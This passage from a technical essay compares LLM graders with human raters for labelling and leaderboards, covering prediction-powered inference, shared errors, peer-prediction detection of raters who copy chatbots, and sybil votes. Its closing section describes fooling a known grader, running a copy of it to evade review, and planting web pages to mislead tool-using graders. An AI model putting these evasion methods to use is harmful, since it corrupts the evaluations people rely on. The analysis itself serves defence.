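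Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested a simpler rule at Google DeepMind. They used 1,918 sentences from Gemini responses, each with a trusted label of accurate or inaccurate. The grader searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its answer was its most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that gave that verdict.

The grader was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual raters, hired through Prolific, were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the grader's confidence was 62% or lower, the grader was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote 71.3%. Using the majority vote for these sentences and the grader's answers for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

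The improvement from 60.5% to 71.3% of 280 sentences amounts to about 30 sentences. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cutoff from among those that worked best on the same sentences, which slightly favours the method. About 206 errors remained in the combined answers, and roughly 125 of them were on sentences where the grader was confident. People never saw these sentences, so better raters could not have corrected those errors.

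The study did not examine cheating, but its figures give an estimate of how much cheating the rule could tolerate. If random answers replaced some of the majority's labels on the 280 sentences, people would remain more accurate than the grader until about half the labels were random. If the replacements were always wrong, people would lose that advantage once about 15% of the labels were replaced. Either kind of replacement could affect only the sentences that went to people, which were 15% of the total.

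Jain and colleagues then showed raters the grader's reasoning and verdict. These raters did much better than unaided raters on sentences the grader had judged correctly, but worse on those it had got wrong. This is close to what *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns of, that a rater given a persuasive explanation may always defer to the machine. The help brought no significant improvement on the uncertain sentences as a whole.

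Showing raters only search results and quotations worked better. It raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the grader was right, and did not lower it where the grader was wrong. With this help and a majority vote, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy.

In a later round, when the raters had more practice, unaided individuals were right 82.7% of the time on the full set, and quotations and search results no longer made a significant difference. Showing raters the grader's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. A buyer would therefore have to keep testing whether the help still improves accuracy.

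### Correcting the grader with a human sample

A leaderboard doesn't need every label to be right. It needs an accurate estimate of how often people prefer one model to another, and a small set of human votes can correct an automated grader's bias in that estimate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method for this, which they tested on data from fields such as astronomy and ecology. For an average, it takes this form:

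estimate = grader's average on all items − (grader's average on the sample − human average on the sample)

Suppose a grader compares models A and B on 100,000 prompts and picks A on 60% of them. On a random sample of 1,000 of those prompts with human votes, the grader picks A 61% of the time and people pick A 52% of the time. The grader's rate is 9 points too high on the sample, so the estimate of how often people would pick A across all the prompts is 60 − 9 = 51%.

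The correction removes the grader's bias on average, whatever its cause, but the estimate is precise only if the grader usually agrees with people on individual items. The margin of error for 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(variance of grader minus human / sample size + variance of grader / number of all items)

The human votes alone would give a margin of error of about 3.1 points. If the grader disagrees with 10% of them, the combined margin is about 1.9 points, the same as about 2,650 human votes would give. If it disagrees with 35%, as in the earlier example of a rater and a grader, the margin grows to about 3.6 points, which is worse than using the human votes alone. A later version of the method, *PPI++* (2023), fixes this by adjusting to the quality of the grader's predictions.

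Neither version corrects bad human votes. Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that the human sample is a gold standard, so the formula counts any difference between the grader and the sample as the grader's error. If sybil accounts cast 20% of the votes in the sample, all for A, the human figure becomes 0.8 × 52 + 20 = 61.6%, and the estimate becomes 60 − (61 − 61.6) = 60.6%. Both rise by 9.6 points, so the contamination carries over to the estimate in full.

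The result would also look convincing. If the grader disagrees with 10% of the honest votes, the margin of error is about 2.5 points, so the leaderboard would show A winning between 58% and 63% of the time. The grader and the human sample would now give almost the same average, and an operator could easily take that agreement as confirmation that both were right.

Random clicking distorts the results much less when the comparison is close. If the same 20% of votes were random, the human figure would be 51.6% and the estimate would be 50.6%.

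The method still makes an attack easier to prevent, because the site needs to trust only 1,000 votes instead of 100,000. It could collect them from people whose identity it has checked, or pay experts to cast them. But an attacker also needs fewer votes to corrupt a smaller sample, and 200 are enough to produce the false result in this example.

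## How automated graders compare with human raters, and the errors they share

In the earlier review example, an automated grader and an expert together cut the share of wrong labels from 25% to 5%. This worked because the grader's mistakes were unrelated to the raters'. Suppose instead that the grader is still right 80% of the time but repeats half of the raters' mistakes. For every 10,000 pairs, the results are:

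| | Grader right | Grader wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Human label right** | 6,750 | 750 |
| **Human label wrong** | 1,250 | 1,250 |

The expert corrects 1,250 wrong labels and never sees the other 1,250, so 12.5% of the dataset stays wrong. Yet everything the buyer can observe looks better than before. The raters and the grader agree on 80% of pairs instead of 65%, the expert has 2,000 pairs to read instead of 3,500, and a larger share of the flagged labels turn out to be wrong (62.5% instead of 57%). The buyer can't see that 15.6% of the pairs on which rater and grader agree have the wrong label, twice the earlier share.

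If the expert makes no mistakes, the general rule is:

wrong labels left = raters' error rate × chance that the grader is wrong when the rater is wrong

The grader's overall accuracy doesn't appear in this formula. A grader that is right only 60% of the time but errs independently of the human raters would leave 10% of the labels wrong, which is better than 12.5%, though the expert would have to read 4,500 pairs. Most studies of graders report accuracy but not how much the graders' errors overlap with those of human raters.

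### How accurate graders are

The broadest comparison uses JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with over 70,000 items that people had already rated. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) had 11 language models rate the same items, usually with the human raters' instructions. They measured agreement on categories with Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement). For graded scores they used Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

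GPT-4o had the highest average correlation, 0.50, and an average kappa of 0.28. These averages hide large differences between tasks. For some datasets, the researchers also estimated how well one human rater matches the combined judgment of several:

| Task | Measure | GPT-4o | One human rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of generated recipes | Correlation | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Consistency of summaries (QAGS) | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
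| English–German translation (2020) | Correlation | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Conversation quality (Topical Chat) | Correlation | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Safety of conversations (DICES-990) | Kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |

When a model refused to answer, the researchers substituted a random rating. Random ratings would pull kappa towards zero but not below it, so the negative figure for safety suggests that GPT-4o disagreed with the raters more often than chance would predict. Agreement was also lower on harder examples. On instruction following, GPT-4o's kappa fell from 0.84 on ordinary examples to 0.58 on adversarial ones, and the kappa of a smaller model, Mixtral-8x7B, fell from 0.54 to 0.06.

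Bavaresco and colleagues found that, on graded scores, all the models agreed more with non-experts than with experts. They speculate that non-experts and models both rely on surface features, while experts apply stricter criteria. Differences between the tasks given to each group may also explain part of the gap. If their speculation is right, automated graders are least independent of non-experts, the raters who most need checking. They also warn that people and models may agree because they have similar biases.

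*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study from the research organisation RAND, compared automated graders directly with non-experts, using experts' scores as the standard. Three administrative assistants scored 47 school essays after some training, and three research assistants with little biology background scored 48 answers about specialised biology. GPT-4.1 scored the same material using the same rubrics.

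On the essays, the non-experts' scores were off by about 16% of the scale on average, and GPT-4.1's error was 3 percentage points lower, a statistically significant difference. On biology, the average error was 18.7% for the non-experts and 12.0% for GPT-4.1. But after the researchers controlled for differences between individual raters, GPT-4.1's advantage on biology shrank to 1.5 points and was no longer significant. With only three people per task, one unusually good or bad rater can greatly affect the comparison. The researchers estimate that the model was more than a thousand times cheaper.

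Dev and colleagues also found that a grader's instructions can matter more than the choice of model. When GPT-4.1 scored how far chatbots had complied with harmful requests, its error was 9.8% with a simple rubric and 46.9% with a prompt tuned by an optimisation program. The program used examples that one language model wrote and another scored, and it probably fitted the prompt to quirks of those examples.

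The recent RAND report tested models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models are probably more accurate, but higher accuracy alone would not show that their remaining mistakes differ from people's.

### Giving the grader outside evidence

A grader is more likely to make different errors from the raters if it has information they lacked. In *Graders Should Cheat*, Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025) gave graders material such as reference answers, image descriptions and guidelines for particular prompts. This raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on RewardBench from 88.1% to 94.4%.

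The researchers also compared each grader's scores with the average of five people's scores on 269 questions about images. An individual human rater's correlation with this average was 0.55. Two Gemini models exceeded that when given the extra material. Reference answers helped most, raising the correlation by more than 0.20. They also helped human raters, but less.

Some of the extra material came from human ratings. For RewardBench, Gemini derived several of the guidelines from 20 rated examples in each subset, then used them to grade the whole subset. The paper also describes having a model turn all the human ratings of an image question into guidelines for that question. A grader that uses such guidelines would partly reproduce the opinions in those ratings, including any from bad raters. A reference answer from a trusted expert avoids this problem, but many preference pairs have no such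 answer.

Tools can give automated graders evidence without an expert. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) let graders search the web and run code. To test fact-checking, they had a model write pairs of long factual responses, then inserted errors into one response in each pair. Three human raters called 18% of the pairs ties and chose the correct response in 76.8% of the rest. A simple grader based on GPT-4o was right 63% of the time without tools and 81% with them. With a more elaborate prompt, the same model reached 78% without tools, and searching added only two points.

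In the test on code, each of 310 pairs contained a correct solution to a competition programming problem and a wrong one written by GPT-4. Graders without tools preferred the correct solution in only 26% to 42% of pairs, which is worse than chance. All the graders used OpenAI's models, and the researchers suggest that the graders favoured the style of a related model. A rater who secretly asked such a chatbot which program was better would probably have made the same mistake, and the grader would have agreed with the rater. Running the code raised accuracy to just over 70%, even for a grader based on the much weaker GPT-3.5.

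Tools were less useful elsewhere. On maths problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, accuracy with tools remained around 56%, and one grader without tools did better. On simple programming tasks, where graders were already right more than 97% of the time, tools lowered accuracy by up to 9 points. The benefit therefore depends on whether a program can check the difference between the responses, and a program can rarely check which reply is kinder or more interesting.

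### Why people and graders make the same mistakes

Findeis and colleagues argue that human raters and models alike judge by the style of the writing when they can't follow the code or check every fact. Hosking and colleagues had found that assertive writing distorts people's perception of factual errors, and several studies have found that graders prefer longer responses. In a test by Zhou and colleagues, the error rate attributed to this preference for length was 73.3% without extra information and 63.6% with it. The rate for errors from favouring the grader's own responses barely changed, from 43.3% to 45.5%.

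**Contaminated training labels.** A reward model trained on bad ratings can't independently check them. In the brand example, coordinated raters supplied half of the labels on pairs involving a brand, so a grader trained on those labels learns to prefer that brand. If the grader then picks the brand in every such pair, it agrees with all of the group's labels and disagrees only with the honest votes against the brand, which are 35% of the labels on those pairs. An expert reviewing the disagreements on that topic would spend the whole review confirming honest votes and would never see the group's.

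A developer can cause the same problem without training a grader, by testing several and keeping the one that agrees most often with the human labels. A developer who does this chooses a grader that repeats half of the raters' mistakes over one whose errors are independent of theirs, because the first agrees with the labels 80% of the time and the second 65%.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how strongly a model's suggestions affect people, with 410 raters and over 7,000 ratings. In the main part of the experiment, raters read 200 quotes from conversations in New York about health and vaccination, and chose which of 20 themes applied to each. Five people rated each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some raters saw no suggestions. Others saw GPT-4's choices, either as text, with or without a note that they came from AI, or already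 highlighted on the screen.

The themes that a majority of raters chose overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% on average when the raters worked without suggestions, and by 81% to 87% when GPT-4's choices were already highlighted. For themes that all five raters chose, the overlap was 8% without suggestions and 38% with them.

The suggestions also made GPT-4 appear much more accurate. Schroeder and colleagues scored it against the majority's labels with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses themes or adds wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against people who had worked alone and 0.79 against people who had seen its suggestions, although its own answers were the same. People who saw the suggestions also produced a different dataset. They found 19 quotes that mentioned basing a vaccine decision on data, while those working alone found four.

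These raters showed no obvious carelessness. They took no less time than the others, and their failure rate on questions that tested basic understanding did not change significantly, so an attention check would not have detected the effect. The study does not establish that the suggestions made the labels worse, since the themes were open to interpretation and the suggestions may have drawn attention to things people had missed. Experts might also have resisted the suggestions more.

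Showing raters the grader's choice can make their labels more accurate but the grader less useful as a check. Suppose raters are 75% accurate, the grader is 80% accurate, and their errors are independent. Raters who see the grader's choice then adopt it on half of the pairs where they would have disagreed. For every 10,000 pairs, they correct 1,000 of their own mistakes and adopt 750 of the grader's. Their accuracy rises to 77.5%, but the number of pairs on which both are wrong rises from 500 to 1,250. Even if reviewers resolve every remaining disagreement correctly, 12.5% of the labels will be wrong instead of 5%. A buyer can avoid this by recording the rater's answer before showing the grader's.

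### Detecting raters who copy a chatbot

Hiding the grader's answer doesn't help if raters secretly consult a similar model. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) use peer prediction to address this problem in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*. Peer prediction is a family of methods that score people by comparing their answers with other people's when nobody knows the right answers.

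Simply rewarding agreement would favour lazy raters. If only 5% of comments are toxic, someone who always answers "not toxic" will agree with nearly everyone. Peer prediction therefore subtracts the agreement that would occur anyway:

score = agreement with peers on the same item − agreement with peers on different items

A rater who always answers "not toxic" scores zero, because they agree with their peers as often on different items as on the same one. But two raters who copy the same chatbot get an excellent score, because their answers match far more often on the same item than on different ones.

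To detect raters who copy a chatbot, the buyer of the labels can also label the items with a chatbot and group them by its label. Within each group, the method compares how often two raters agree on the same item with how often they agree on different items. Someone who copies the chatbot gives every item in a group the same answer, so they agree with another rater no more often on the same item than on different ones. Honest raters still agree more often on the same item, because they notice things that the chatbot's label doesn't capture.

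For example, suppose that A and B are equally often the better response, and that honest raters and the chatbot are each right 80% of the time with independent errors. Two honest raters agree on 68% of items. Within the group that the chatbot labels A, each of them chooses A 68% of the time, so their answers to different items match 0.68² + 0.32² = 56.5% of the time. Their score is 0.68 − 0.565 = 0.115. The table compares other pairs of raters:

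| Pair of raters | Ordinary score | Score using the chatbot's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Two honest raters | 0.18 | 0.115 |
| Two who copy the chatbot exactly | 0.50 | 0 |
| One honest rater and one who copies | 0.18 | 0 |
| One honest rater and one who clicks at random | 0 | 0 |
| Two accounts that follow an unrelated secret plan | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The last row shows a serious limit for detecting fraud. Accounts that follow their operator's own plan share a lot that no chatbot explains, so the method rewards them when it compares them with each other, though a single such account among honest peers would score zero.

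#### The assumptions behind the score

Zhang and colleagues prove that honesty gives nearly the best possible score under the strong condition that the buyer's chatbot labels account for almost everything the cheats' labels share with one another and with the right answers. Under that condition, even a rater who studies the items can gain very little by cleverly mixing personal judgment with a chatbot's answers.

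A weaker condition is enough against simpler cheats, who answer some items honestly and copy or guess the rest. Two honest raters must have more in common, beyond what the buyer's labels explain, than either two copiers or an honest rater and a copier.

To test these conditions, the researchers had five language models label real datasets three times each. The strong condition generally failed, because the labels from two runs of the same model were still related after accounting for a third run. The weaker condition generally held if the buyer used the same model as the cheats.

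Variation between runs greatly affects the copiers' score. In the example above, if each run departs from the chatbot's usual answer on 5% of items, two copiers score 0.077 instead of zero. At 10% they score 0.115, the same as two honest raters.

The proofs also assume that an honest rater's answer and a chatbot's are related only through the right answer. This conflicts with the evidence that people and models share some preferences. If both favor long responses, the chatbot's labels will explain part of the agreement among honest raters, and those raters will get less credit for agreeing.

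#### How well it finds cheats

The researchers tested the method on 3,459 social media comments, each rated by five people, and on 10,461 preference pairs, each rated by two ordinary raters and two experts. They treated all the original raters as honest and replaced some with simulated cheats. Some cheats reported GPT-4's labels, some guessed, and some gave the most common label 90% of the time. Each type made up between 0% and 20% of the raters.

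The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen original rater scores higher than a randomly chosen cheat, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The figure in brackets is the 10th percentile across trials.

| Method | Toxic comments | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | 0.60 (0.40) | 0.65 (0.40) |
| Dawid-Skene | 0.85 (0.79) | 0.68 (0.41) |
| Ordinary peer prediction | 0.89 (0.83) | 0.70 (0.43) |
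| Peer prediction with chatbot labels | 0.91 (0.87) | 0.85 (0.77) |

The new method helped most on preference pairs. In some trials on these pairs, the older methods ranked cheating raters above honest ones, as they tend to do when accounts agree for the wrong reasons. Even when the buyer labelled only half of the items, the new method beat ordinary peer prediction in nearly all the tests.

A score of 0.85 is too low to justify dismissing people automatically, because a cheat would outscore an honest rater in about 15% of comparisons. Some of the original raters may have been cheats themselves, which would make the method look worse than it is. But the simulated copiers used the chatbot for every item, and a real rater who used it only for difficult ones would be harder to detect.

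Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Dawid-Skene often does better than their method when few raters use a chatbot, or when each uses a different one. They suggest that a buyer who doesn't know which model the cheats use calculate the score with several models and keep the lowest result. They also warn that the method could reward people's common mistakes if models become much better than people at the task. The method is therefore best suited to questions of taste, where the buyer wants to know what people think even if a chatbot's answer would be more polished.

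### Minority views that look like errors

On questions of taste, a grader that represents the majority's view may treat honest disagreement as noise. Suppose a careful rater has an unpopular preference that matters on 40 of 100 pairs, and the grader always picks the majority's choice on those. If the rater also disagrees with the grader on 29% of the rest, as the careful rater did in the earlier example, that makes about 57 disagreements, more than the 50 or so expected from someone who clicks at random. A filter that removes everyone with more than 40 would remove both.

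Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, examine what happens when an item has several valid ratings. Suppose 70% of raters call a comment toxic. All the raters might think either answer is reasonable, with 70% choosing "toxic" when forced to pick one. Or 70% might firmly believe the comment is toxic and 30% firmly believe it isn't. The usual practice of taking the majority answer as correct treats both cases the same. But if a grader answered "not toxic", every rater would accept that answer in the first case, while most would reject it in the second.

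One proposal is to let raters mark every answer they consider reasonable. In a study of five commercial models that rated comments for toxicity, the usual selection method chose a grader that performed 34% worse than the one chosen by the proposed method. The proposal is convincing for ambiguous items, but it doesn't identify bad raters. The method's model is based on the assumption that all raters make mistakes at the same rate, which is false in a workforce that mixes careful people with people who click at random.

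Repeated items can help separate raters who click at random from those who hold firm minority views. But coordinated raters can also be perfectly consistent, and their answers may look exactly like those of an honest minority. To tell the two groups apart, the buyer would need to know whether the accounts belong to different people.

### Manipulating a known grader

An automated grader also gives attackers a single target. Dev and colleagues note that language models used as graders are vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make them give the wrong result. A trick that fools a grader can work on every item it checks, whereas different human raters may not all fall for it.

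Raters who know which grader the buyer uses can run a copy and submit its choices as their own. If the grader is right 80% of the time, a fifth of their labels will be wrong, but the grader will never disagree with them, so the expert will never see their work. They would also rank highest in the project by agreement with the grader. Peer prediction could expose them, since the buyer can use the grader's own labels to calculate the score.

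Giving automated graders tools creates another way to manipulate them. The fact-checking system of Findeis and colleagues relies on a language model to judge web search results and doesn't otherwise verify them. Someone who wants to promote a false claim could publish pages that support it. This would be easiest on obscure subjects, where few other pages contradict the claim.

Using several different graders makes an attack harder. Suppose a buyer has three graders that are each right 80% of the time with independent errors, and sends a label to an expert if any grader disagrees with it. A wrong label escapes review only if all three graders make the same mistake, which happens 0.8% of the time. If an attacker controls one of the three, 4% of wrong labels escape. If the buyer had only one grader and the attacker controlled it, all wrong labels would escape. However, using three graders this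 way also sends about 49% of correct labels to the expert, even when nobody is attacking.

Real graders are less independent than this. Schroeder and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with those of Llama, a model from a different company, and found an F1 score of 0.62. Against the labels of people who had worked alone, GPT-4 scored 0.47 and Llama 0.44, so the models agreed more with each other than with the human raters. If three graders are all wrong on the same 10% of pairs, the buyer will miss at least 10% of wrong labels however the grades are combined, provided that the raters' mistakes are independent of the graders'. An attacker who finds a weakness common to all three graders can cause the buyer to miss many more.

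Human audits can reveal shared errors if they include pairs on which the rater and the grader agree. The auditors must be trustworthy and must not see the rater's or the grader's choice beforehand. In the example at the start of this section, checking 200 such pairs would reveal about 31 wrong labels, compared with about 15 if the errors were independent. But an audit of this size, like a small set of trusted items, may include no pairs on a narrow topic under attack. In a specialised field, the auditors may also have to come from the same small group as the raters.
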